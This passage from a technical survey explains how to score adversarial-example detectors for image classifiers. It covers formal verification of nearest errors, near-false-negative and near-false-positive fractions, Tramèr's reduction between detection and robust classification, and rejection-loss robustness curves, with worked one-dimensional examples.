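These definitions don't involve an attack, but the published figures depend on a search method. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is linear in any region where none of them switches between these two states. Bastani and colleagues search only the linear region around each image, and only for the class with the second-highest score. This takes about 1.5 seconds per image on LeNet, but it can miss a closer error outside that region or in another class. Their distances may therefore be too large and their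 frequencies too low, so the true frequency for LeNet is at least 7.15%.

The literature uses "pointwise robustness" inconsistently. The term was originally defined as the exact distance, but *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an upper bound on that distance, obtained from attacks.

### Proving that no closer error exists

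Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found the exact distance, up to a small tolerance, for some images on a small network. They used a verifier, a program that either proves that no point in a region breaks a stated property of a network or returns a point that does. For a clean image and a chosen wrong class, the search works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack to find an adversarial example of that class. Its distance from the clean image is the upper limit, and the lower limit starts at 0.
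2. Ask the verifier whether any image of the wrong class lies within a distance halfway between the limits.
3. If the verifier returns such an image, lower the upper limit to its distance. If it proves that none exists, raise the lower limit to the halfway distance.
4. Repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

This is a binary search. If the first attack finds an example at a distance of 0.042, about six rounds are enough.

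The researchers used a 97%-accurate MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 24 nodes. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest adversarial example for each of the nine wrong classes. Using the L-infinity distance, 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network finished. The nearest adversarial examples were 0.038 away on average, compared with 0.042 for those from a strong iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner.

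The attack was therefore close to the best possible on average, but in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. In the most extreme cases, the attack first moved away from the nearest example and then settled on one farther away. Its poor results also tended to occur on the same images. For one image of a 9, the proven nearest examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's, depending on the target class.

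Carlini and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the network repeatedly trains on attacks against itself. In 35 cases, the search for the nearest adversarial example finished on both the ordinary network and a version trained this way. The average distance to that example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. An attack could not have established this, because the distance it found might have grown only because the attack worked less well on the new network. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest example closer, by 12.8% on average.

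The proof covers every possible attack, but only for those images and target classes on that network. Most of the 90 searches on the ordinary network timed out, and those that finished may not be typical of the rest.

### Two fractions that include the detector

Pointwise robustness describes a classifier alone. Joosse adapted the idea to detectors by including the detector's output in the definition of an error. He also fixed the radius in advance, so the result for each clean input is a yes or no instead of a distance. He reasoned that if a detector makes few mistakes, few clean inputs should have a mistake nearby.

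The near-false-negative fraction is the share of clean test inputs that have a false negative (a point that the classifier gets wrong and the detector does not flag) within the radius. The near-false-positive fraction is the share that have a false positive (a point that the classifier gets right and the detector flags) within the radius.

To write these as formulas, let X be the set of clean test inputs and y(x) the true class of x. Let g(x′) be 1 if the detector flags x′ and 0 if it lets x′ pass, and let B(x, ε) be the set of all points within ε of x. Then:

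- near-false-negative fraction = |{x ∈ X : some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ y(x) and g(x′) = 0}| / |X|
- near-false-positive fraction = |{x ∈ X : some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) = y(x) and g(x′) = 1}| / |X|

The formulas use only clean inputs, so they don't require a set of generated attacks. They assume that every point within the radius has the same true class as the clean input, which is reasonable only if the radius is small. They also cover only the chosen distance metric. For example, a near-false-negative fraction of zero under the L-infinity distance doesn't rule out an attack that rotates the image.

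The point x′ can be the clean input itself. If the classifier gets a clean image wrong and the detector lets it pass, the image counts towards the near-false-negative fraction at every radius. Likewise, every correctly classified clean image that the detector flags counts towards the near-false-positive fraction. If the classifier gets every clean image in the test set right, the near-false-positive fraction is at least the FPR.

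### A one-dimensional example

Suppose we add a detector to the classifier that is wrong on inputs above 1, and the detector flags every input from 0.95 to 1.2, inclusive. This divides the number line into four parts.

| Input | Classifier | Detector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | Right | Passes | A correct answer goes through |
| From 0.95 to 1 | Right | Flags | False positive |
| Above 1, up to 1.2 | Wrong | Flags | The detector stops an error |
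| Above 1.2 | Wrong | Passes | False negative |

The clean inputs are again 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. At a radius of 0.2, they can reach at most 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.15. None gets past 1.2, so the near-false-negative fraction is 0/4. The input 0.95 is itself a false positive and 0.9 is within 0.2 of one, so the near-false-positive fraction is 2/4.

At a radius of 0.3, the input 0.95 can reach 1.25, which is a false negative. The input 0.9 can reach exactly 1.2, which the detector still flags. The near-false-negative fraction is therefore 1/4. At a radius of 0.6, every input except 0 can exceed 1.2, so the fraction is 3/4.

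| Radius | Near-false-negative fraction | Near-false-positive fraction | Share with any misclassified point within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.6 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The last column leaves out the detector. At a radius of 0.3, it doesn't count the input 0.7, which can move up only as far as 1, where the classifier is still right. The formula for adversarial frequency counts this input because its pointwise robustness is exactly 0.3. The two differ only when an input's distance to the boundary exactly equals the radius.

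A test with an attack could make this detector look much better. Suppose the attack raises each input until the classifier errs, just above 1, and then stops. At a radius of 0.6, it succeeds on three of the four inputs, and the detector flags all three, for a TPR of 100%. But all three inputs also have false negatives within that radius, which the attack would have found by going a little further.

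The example also illustrates that increasing the radius never lowers either fraction, because every point within the smaller radius is also within the larger one. TPR and AUC, however, can improve when the attacker is allowed larger changes, since Granese and colleagues found that large changes were much easier to detect than small ones. The near-false-negative fraction avoids this problem by letting the attacker use a small change even when a large one is allowed.

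There is no obvious radius to choose, and a result at one radius doesn't show what happens at larger ones. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to similar scores for classifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Two networks may withstand all changes up to ε on the same share of inputs, although one would fail at a slightly larger radius and the other only at a much larger one. The paper instead reports the distribution, across inputs, of the largest radius at which a verifier can prove the classifier's answer correct. For 11 of the 12 MNIST classifiers in the first set of experiments, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which a few inputs withstand much larger changes than the rest.

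The same could be done for detectors. In the one-dimensional example, the distances to the nearest false negative are 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, which determine the near-false-negative fraction at any radius. But finding the distances takes more computation than checking one radius. Joosse chose an L-infinity radius of 0.002 partly because the solver took longer at larger radii, and partly because many of the images already had a false negative or false positive within 0.002.

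### Why neither fraction is enough alone

A useless detector can have a near-false-negative fraction of zero by flagging every input, which leaves no false negatives, or a near-false-positive fraction of zero by flagging nothing, which leaves no false positives. The next table compares these two detectors with three others in the one-dimensional example, all at a radius of 0.3.

| What the detector flags | Near-false-negative fraction | Near-false-positive fraction |
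|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| From 0.95 to 1.2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| From 0.95 to 1.3 | 0/4 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 0/4 | 4/4 |
| Everything above 1 | 0/4 | 0/4 |

Raising the upper end of the flagged range from 1.2 to 1.3 removes the last nearby false negative and adds no false positives, because the classifier is wrong throughout the added part. Lowering the bottom end from 0.95 to 0.6 would add false positives without catching any more errors.

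Only the detector in the last row scores zero on both fractions, and it flags exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Any detector that scores zero on both must do the same within the radius around every test input, because with no false negatives there it flags every misclassified point, and with no false positives it flags no correctly classified one. This standard is very demanding, and a detector may be useful without coming close to it.

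Many detectors have an adjustable threshold. Lowering it makes them flag more inputs, so the near-false-negative fraction cannot rise and the near-false-positive fraction cannot fall. Researchers could report both fractions at several thresholds, much as they do error rates in an ROC curve. An operator could then choose a threshold based on how harmful a missed attack would be compared with a false alarm.

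### How much of the result is due to the classifier

The near-false-negative fraction can't exceed the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within the radius, because every false negative is a misclassified point. The two are equal if the detector flags nothing, as in the first row of the table above.

A low near-false-negative fraction may be due mostly to the classifier. Suppose one classifier has a misclassified point near 5% of inputs, and adding a detector leaves a near-false-negative fraction of 4%. A second classifier has a misclassified point near 90% of inputs, and its detector leaves a fraction of 30%. The first system is safer by this measure, but its detector protects only a fifth of the inputs at risk, while the second system's detector protects two thirds. To judge a detector, a researcher needs to run the same computation with and without it.

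For inputs that the classifier gets right, the share with a misclassified point nearby equals adversarial frequency, apart from the exact ties described earlier. The two measures can differ for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial frequency includes such an input only if the classifier's answer changes somewhere within the radius, while the upper limit here always includes it because the input is itself a misclassified point.

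### How many questions the solver has to answer

Joosse computed the two fractions with Marabou, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver that verifies neural networks. Given a list of variables and constraints, an SMT solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that no such values exist. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, the method behind the binary searches described above. Reluplex is still in use, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a verification framework around it for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

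Each clean digit image needs at most ten queries. The search for a false negative takes up to nine, one for each wrong class. Each of these queries checks whether the classifier could choose that class without the detector flagging the image, and the solver can stop at the first success. The search for a false positive takes only one query, because there is only one correct class. Joosse used 200 images, so each detector needs at most 2,000 queries.

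This count needs no binary search because the radius is fixed. Finding the distance to the nearest false negative would require repeating the nine queries at each radius the search tries. With six rounds, as in the example from Carlini and colleagues, that could take 54 queries per image.

### What goes into one query

The 32 hidden nodes in Joosse's classifier are all ReLUs. One of his detectors is a network with a single hidden layer of ten ReLU nodes and two outputs, one for "adversarial" and one for "not adversarial". For this pair, a query that looks for a false negative contains the following:

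1. **Pixels.** Each pixel of the unknown image gets a variable, and each variable must stay within ε of the original pixel. At a radius of 0.002, a pixel with a value of 0.5 may take any value from 0.498 to 0.502.
2. **The classifier.** Each hidden node gets two variables, one for the weighted sum of its inputs and one for the result after the ReLU. The weighted sum is a linear equation, and the result must equal the larger of 0 and that sum. Each of the ten scores gets one variable and one linear equation.
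3. **The wrong class.** Nine inequalities require the chosen wrong class to have a higher score than every other class.
4. **The detector.** Its nodes get variables and equations in the same way. Its inputs are set equal to the classifier's pixels, hidden values or scores, depending on which of them the detector reads.
5. **The verdict.** One last inequality requires the "not adversarial" output to be higher than the "adversarial" one.

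For a false positive, the correct class must have the highest score and the detector's inequality is reversed. If the detector is a linear support vector machine, step 4 needs no extra variables, and the detector's decision is a single inequality on a weighted sum.

The solver requires all the constraints in a query to hold at once, but the classifier is wrong if any one of the nine wrong classes wins. Joosse therefore uses nine copies of the query, which differ only in the winning class.

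With shared variables merged, a query for this pair has 880 variables and 42 ReLUs. The ReLUs cause most of the difficulty, because everything else is linear and solvers handle linear constraints quickly. A ReLU is linear in each of its two states. It outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when the sum is positive. A solver can therefore split the query into one case for each combination of states, but 42 ReLUs have 2⁴² combinations, or about 4.4 trillion.

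*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these splits. It computes upper and lower limits for each variable, which often show that a ReLU can be in only one state. The limits are tighter when the radius is small, which makes small radii much easier for the solver. Suppose a node's weighted sum is 0.7 on the original image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 50. If each pixel can change by at most 0.002, the sum can change by at most 0.1. It stays between 0.6 and 0.8, so the ReLU is always active and needs no split. At a radius of 0.02, the sum could lie anywhere from −0.3 to 1.7, so both states are possible.

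When a ReLU could still be in either state, the solver first tries to repair the values. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output, and that returns any input from 0 to 1 unchanged. The solver must determine whether an input in that range can give an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The first ReLU's result must then rise to 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule because its weighted sum is still 0. The solver raises that sum to 0.5, which requires an input of 0.5 and a sum of −0.5 at the second ReLU. These values satisfy every constraint, so the solver has found an answer without splitting any cases.

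If repeated repairs to a ReLU fail, the solver splits it. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of them often determined the state of all the others.

### What the answers prove

If the solver finds a solution to any of the nine queries, the solution is an image that anyone can check, as with a successful attack. If the solver proves that none of the nine queries has a solution, which attacks can't do, then no attack can produce a false negative within the radius of that input.

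If a query runs out of time, its input is undecided and the fraction can only be given as a range. For example, if 120 of 200 inputs have a false negative nearby, 70 provably have none and 10 are undecided, the near-false-negative fraction is between 60% and 65%.

The proofs have small gaps. Katz and colleagues use floating-point arithmetic for speed and check for accumulated rounding errors, but they don't claim that the checks make every answer certain. Joosse adds that a bug in the solver or a mistake in the query could also produce a wrong conclusion.

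The solver can also find images that ordinary files can't store, because it treats pixels as real numbers, while those files use 256 brightness levels about 0.004 apart. No two different images stored this way are within 0.002 of each other. Joosse's images didn't keep to these levels because he had added fractional noise, but an attacker limited to ordinary image files couldn't use a false negative that close to another such file. Bastani and colleagues had a similar problem. Their solutions were often no longer adversarial after being rounded to whole levels, so when they made examples for training, they required the wrong class to win by a clear margin.

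A proof for one input also doesn't carry over to unchecked inputs, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, so the two fractions are still estimates from a sample. If a solver proves that none of 200 randomly chosen inputs has a false negative nearby, the share of all inputs that have one could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

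## Third view: score the classifier and the detector as one system

The near-false-negative and near-false-positive fractions measure the detector's mistakes. Someone who relies on the whole system gets a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and doesn't care whether an attack failed because the classifier resisted it or because the detector flagged it. On this view, the classifier and detector should get a joint score.

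### Why score them together

In an earlier example, the system with the more effective detector was less safe than the other because its classifier was weaker. A researcher who wants to improve detectors would study the more effective detector, but an operator would choose the safer system, provided it didn't raise many more false alarms.

Some systems have no separate detector to score. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues built an image classifier with one extra "adversarial" class, so a single network both classifies and detects.

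A joint score also lets researchers compare a new detector's results with those of the attack-resistant classifiers ranked on RobustBench.

### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the pair as one classifier that may decline to answer. Let h(x) be the class that the classifier gives x if the detector lets x pass, and ⊥ if the detector flags it. A clean input x fails at radius ε if at least one of these holds:

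- The system gets x itself wrong or flags it.
- Some point within ε of x gets a wrong class and passes the detector.

Robust risk with detection is the share of inputs that fail:

R(ε) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y(x), or some x′ in B(x, ε) has h(x′) ∉ {y(x), ⊥}]

Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. If the detector never flags anything, the two measures equal the classifier's ordinary robust risk and robust accuracy.

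The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the score behaves. The classifier is wrong on inputs above 1, the clean inputs are 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and the radius is 0.3.

| What the detector flags | Near-false-negative fraction | Clean inputs flagged | Robust risk with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/4 | 0/4 | 2/4 |
| From 0.95 to 1.2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| From 0.95 to 1.3 | 0/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
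| Everything | 0/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Everything above 1 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |

A detector that flags everything now gets the worst possible score, so this score alone rules it out. But the joint score doesn't reflect every improvement. Extending the flagged range from 1.2 to 1.3 removes the last nearby false negative, yet the risk stays at 1/4. The input involved, 0.95, fails in both cases because the detector flags it when it is clean.

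### How the risk relates to the near-false-negative fraction

There are three ways for an input to fail:

1. The detector flags the clean input.
2. The classifier gets the clean input wrong and the detector lets it pass.
3. Some altered version within the radius is a false negative.

In case 2, the clean input is itself a false negative, so cases 2 and 3 together are exactly the inputs in the near-false-negative fraction. This leaves two groups, the inputs with a false negative within the radius and the inputs that the detector flags when clean. The share of inputs in at least one group can't be smaller than the first group or larger than the sum of both:

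near-false-negative fraction ≤ R(ε) ≤ near-false-negative fraction + share of clean inputs flagged

Suppose a solver finds a nearby false negative for 60 of 100 images, and the detector flags five of the 100 when they are clean. The risk is then between 60% and 65%. Counting how many of those five are among the 60 gives the exact figure without further solver queries.

At a low false positive rate, the two measures are nearly equal. The risk does not include the near-false-positive fraction, because a false alarm counts only when the input is completely unaltered.

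### What a detector adds to a classifier

Comparing the joint score with the classifier's own score shows how much the detector contributes. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacks against itself and paired with two detectors. One flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. The other, called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short PGD search around the received image and flags the image if the predicted class changes.

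| System | Clean images flagged | Clean images answered correctly | Robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
| With confidence threshold | 13.0% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| With CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 56.7% |

With the confidence threshold, the system loses six percentage points of correct answers on clean images and gains 2.4 points under attack. With CPR, it loses less and gains more. Both detectors would look better in a table of detection rates alone, because the classifier resists nearly half of the attacks without them.

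These robust accuracies come from attacks, so the true values may be lower.

### Turning a detector into a slow classifier

Tramèr's main result is that a good detector already contains a good classifier. Suppose a system has a robust risk with detection of β at radius ε. Then there is a classifier, with no option to decline, whose robust risk at radius ε/2 is at most β. When this classifier receives an image z, it works as follows:

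1. Run the original system on z. If the system gives a class, return that class.
2. If the system flags z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the system doesn't flag, and return the class it gives that point.
3. If the system flags every such point, guess.

To see why this works, take any clean input x on which the original system doesn't fail at radius ε. The system gives x the right class, and it either classifies correctly or flags every point within ε of x. Now suppose an attacker moves x to a point z at most ε/2 away.

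If the system gives z a class, the class is right, because z is within ε of x. If the system flags z, the search in step 2 will find an unflagged point, because x is unflagged and within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different point first, but that point is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the point is within ε of x and its class is also right.

The new classifier is therefore robust at radius ε/2 wherever the original system is robust at radius ε. It is also at least as accurate on clean inputs, because it copies every answer the system gives.

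In the one-dimensional example, let the detector flag everything from 0.95 to 1.2. The system is then robust on the input 0.9 at a radius of 0.3. An attacker moves 0.9 by 0.15 to 1.05, where the ordinary classifier is wrong and the detector flags the input. The new classifier searches from 0.9 to 1.2. The only unflagged points in that range are below 0.95, where the ordinary classifier is right, so the new classifier returns the right class.

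The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If each bit is sent three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, half as many, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because there are far too many images within the radius to try them all. No known shortcut reliably finds an unflagged one for a neural network. But the construction needs no new training data, because it uses the existing system unchanged and adds computation only when classifying an image.

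Tramèr also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. If every classifier with a given clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε, then every detector system with that clean accuracy has a robust risk with detection of at least β at radius 2ε. The paper gives the detector's radius as ε/2, but the construction supports only the weaker statement at 2ε.

### Turning a classifier into a slow detector

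Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at radius ε/2 can be turned into a system with a robust risk with detection of at most β at radius ε. The system searches all points within ε/2 of the image it receives, and flags the image if the classifier gives any of them a different class from the image itself. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of a clean input x. The search around x then finds no other class, so the system answers x correctly. If an attacker moves x to a point z at most ε away and the system doesn't flag z, the classifier must give every point within ε/2 of z the same class as z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gives it the right class and gives z that same class.

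Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a midpoint always exists under the L2 and L-infinity distances. If the distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no midpoint, and the proof fails. Sticker attacks fall outside both results because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

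Unlike the first construction, the converse lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The system flags every clean input within ε/2 of a change of class, even if the classifier gets that input right. Its accuracy on clean inputs is therefore only the classifier's robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for an L-infinity radius of 8/255 gets 93.6% of images right when they are clean and 75.28% under attack. A detector built from it for a radius of 16/255 would classify at most 75.28% of clean images correctly, a loss of at least 18 percentage points.

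CPR is a fast approximation of this construction. It replaces the exhaustive search with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and uses a much smaller search radius, about 1.4/255, to limit the number of clean images it flags.

### A plausibility check for published detectors

Tramèr uses the first construction to test whether a detector's reported results are believable. Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The construction would turn this detector into a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in 2022 that used no extra training data reached about 79% at that radius, so experts would closely examine a paper that reported a 90% classifier directly. The detector result attracts less suspicion, because many researchers assume that detection is easier and there are few established results to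 compare it with.

If a detector's reported score implies a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have made an unreported breakthrough in classification or the score is wrong. This check uses only published numbers, so it doesn't require designing an attack.

Most papers don't report robust risk with detection, but an upper limit follows from three common figures. An input can fail only if the classifier gets it wrong when clean, the detector flags it when clean, or an attack on it gets past the detector. Adding the three rates gives

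R(ε) ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error,

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses. The sum may count some inputs twice, so a paper's figures may imply even better robustness than this limit suggests. Tramèr takes the reported FNR as if it applied to the worst possible attack, since that is what a claim of robustness amounts to.

On CIFAR-10, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a clean error of 5%, an FNR of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20% against adaptive attacks with an L2 radius of 4. These rates add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. That implies that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

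### Twelve of fourteen detectors implied a breakthrough

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors and found that 12 implied better robust classifiers than any known at the time. Five of the 12 are below, and four of those appeared in earlier sections. All radii are L2 distances.

| Detector | Dataset | Radius | Implied robust accuracy at half the radius | Best known classifier at half the radius |
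|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Most of the gaps are large, but three of the 12 detectors, including KD-BU, have gaps of seven percentage points or less. The sample was also not random, because Tramèr chose papers partly because their figures fitted the formula, which excluded papers that reported only an AUC.

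The scores were inflated mainly because most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, the same problem that motivated the first view. The detector by Raghuram and colleagues was tested against adaptive attacks, but the check suggests they were too weak. Later attacks broke many of the surveyed detectors, as the check would have predicted.

On MNIST, the same detector's designers report an FNR of at most 5% and an FPR of at most 20% at their chosen L2 radius of 8.9. These figures can't be right, because that radius is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit. An attacker could therefore often turn a 4 into a real, clean 9. The system then fails on the clean 9 if the detector flags it, or on the 4 if the detector lets the 9 pass.

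The check can cast doubt on a robustness claim but can't confirm one. Two of the 14 detectors passed because they reported modest robustness, and a weak attack can also produce a modest figure.

### The comparison with proved results

Weak attacks can't inflate a certified result, because it is a proved lower limit on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reaches 39% at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The converse construction would turn it into a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The fast certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reaches 37% at that radius. When the radii are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detector reaches 32% at 16/255.

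So in the proved results, detection roughly doubles the radius at the same accuracy, as the two constructions predict. This comparison covers only one pair of systems at two radii. Tramèr also cautions that the reduction means less for certified systems, because extra computation clearly helps with proofs. Given unlimited time, a program could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the radius.

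### Would slow classifiers be easier to build?

The check assumes that a very robust classifier would be surprising even if it were impractically slow. If slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, a detector's results could imply that a slow one exists without being suspicious. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether they are easier to build, but gives two reasons to doubt it.

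Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simplified task with two overlapping clouds of points, a more robust classifier needs more training data, however much computation is available. Real networks also seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the resulting classifier does far worse on new ones.

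Theoretical work gives some support to the other side. For certain artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient one does. Marro's *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* proves that attacking a classifier is NP-complete while defending it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which most theorists believe is harder. A defender with enough time could therefore succeed where a fast one can't, at least in the worst case.

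In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that when the computing resources of attackers and defenders differ by a quadratic factor, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders in a class. The theorem alone doesn't determine which of these a task such as CIFAR-10 has. None of this work has produced a slow image classifier that beats the fast ones, so Tramèr's doubt remains reasonable but unproved.

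Fast classifiers have improved since the survey. Chen and colleagues put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 67% in 2023, for an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Bunzel's list, which draws on RobustBench, shows 75.28% at that radius and 87.28% at an L2 radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, the best result is 62.12% at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The newest classifier on the list dates from 2024.

Several of the surveyed detectors still imply robust accuracies above these records. A classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so no listed classifier can exceed the record at one radius when tested at a larger one. *GAT* implied 90% at an L2 radius of 0.85, above the record of 87.28% at the smaller radius of 0.5. A 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues implied 81% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, above the record of 75.28% at 8/255.

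Better classifiers have made at least one detector result more believable. Results for a 2019 detector by Ma and Liu implied 68% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, when the best classifier in the survey had 55%. The current record holder has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, so it might well reach 68% at 1/255. Anyone who uses this check therefore needs up-to-date records.

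### Flagging a barely changed input is free

Under robust risk with detection, flagging a clean input counts as an error, but flagging an altered one does not, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that this ignores a real harm. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, the car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to step in. An attacker who can't cause a wrong answer could still shut the system down by triggering its detector.

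In principle, a system could classify the exact clean images correctly and flag every other input. Its robust risk with detection would be zero at every radius that doesn't reach another clean image, even though the smallest change to an image would make the system flag it instead of classifying it.

Chen and colleagues therefore introduce a rejection loss, a charge between 0 and 1 for flagging an altered input. The charge depends on the distance r from the clean input and never increases with r. They reason that a system should be able to classify an input after a small change, while declining to answer may be the best option after a large one. They use two forms:

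- The step loss is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 beyond that, for a chosen α₀ between 0 and 1.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where a larger t makes the charge fall faster.

With a radius of 0.4 and t = 2, the penalty for flagging a change is 0.90 when the change is 0.02, 0.25 when it is 0.2, and zero when it is 0.4.

The total robust loss accounts for both rejections and wrong answers, averaged over all inputs. An input's loss is 1 if there is a false negative within ε of it. Otherwise, its loss is the largest rejection loss an attacker can cause within ε, which is the rejection loss at the nearest flagged point.

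In the one-dimensional example, take the detector that flags 0.95 to 1.2, a radius of 0.3 and a ramp loss with t = 1.

| Clean input | What the attacker can cause | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0.7 | A flag at distance 0.25 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | A flag at distance 0.05 | 5/6 |
| 0.95 | A false negative | 1 |

The total robust loss is (0 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, twice the robust risk with detection, which is 0.25. The difference comes from the inputs 0.7 and 0.9, where the most the attacker can do is get them flagged.

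### The robustness curve

The right rejection loss depends on the use, and a researcher may not know it in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a robustness curve, from which others can calculate the total robust loss for any rejection loss that falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance ε. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of inputs that meet two conditions:

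- The system answers correctly, without flagging, at every point within αε.
- It never gives an unflagged wrong answer at any point within ε.

At α = 0, a flag counts as an error only on a clean input, and the curve gives robust accuracy with detection. At α = 1, every flag within ε counts as an error, as if the system could not decline to answer.

In the one-dimensional example, the curve starts at 3/4. It falls to 2/4 at α = 1/6, where the input 0.9 can reach a flagged point, and to 1/4 at α = 5/6, where the input 0.7 can reach one too. For a step loss, the total robust loss is 1 minus the height of the curve at α₀. For the ramp loss with t = 1, it is the area above the curve, which here is (1/4 × 1/6) + (2/4 × 4/6) + (3/4 × 1/6) = 0.5, the same result as the direct calculation.

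The choice of rejection loss can change which system has the lower loss. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Chen and colleagues compared CPR with a confidence threshold, each on its own adversarially trained classifier. If flagging altered images carries no penalty, CPR has the lower loss, 0.039 against 0.060. Under the ramp loss with t = 2, the threshold has the lower loss, 0.075 against 0.133, because CPR flags more of the moderately altered images.

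This trade-off arises because CPR tries to flag every point within some distance of the decision boundary. Suppose there are two classes and every clean input is correctly classified and at least 0.3 from the boundary. If the system flags everything within 0.1 of the boundary, it answers correctly after any change smaller than 0.2. An attacker needs a change of at least 0.4 to cross the flagged zone and cause an undetected error. A wider zone would stop larger attacks, but smaller changes would be enough to get an input flagged.

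### A detector that flags almost every small change

Chen and colleagues use confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) to show the size of the problem. This earlier method trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and flags images with low confidence. On MNIST, it flags only 1.82% of clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection is 75.50% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, where most of the other systems in the comparison score 0%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02 causes CCAT to flag the image.

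The total robust loss at a radius of 0.4 shows the distance at which the detector starts flagging inputs. Each column below uses a step loss that assigns the full loss to any flag up to the stated distance.

| System | Clean images only | Up to 0.004 | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CPR | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.098 |

CCAT's loss jumps between 0.004 and 0.02. Its loss of 0.994 at 0.02 is slightly above the 99.30% because the loss also counts images with an undetected error within 0.4. CPR flags a similar share of clean images, 1.99%, but its loss barely changes across the table. A system can therefore be robust by this measure without flagging tiny changes.

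The evidence for CCAT's false alarms is stronger than the evidence for its robustness, because a better attack could only raise the false alarm figure of 99.30% and lower the robust accuracy of 75.50%. An earlier attack, from the original CCAT work, had put the robust accuracy at 85.30%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, the newer attack cut CCAT's score from 38.20% to 8.80%.

### How this compares with the near-false-positive fraction

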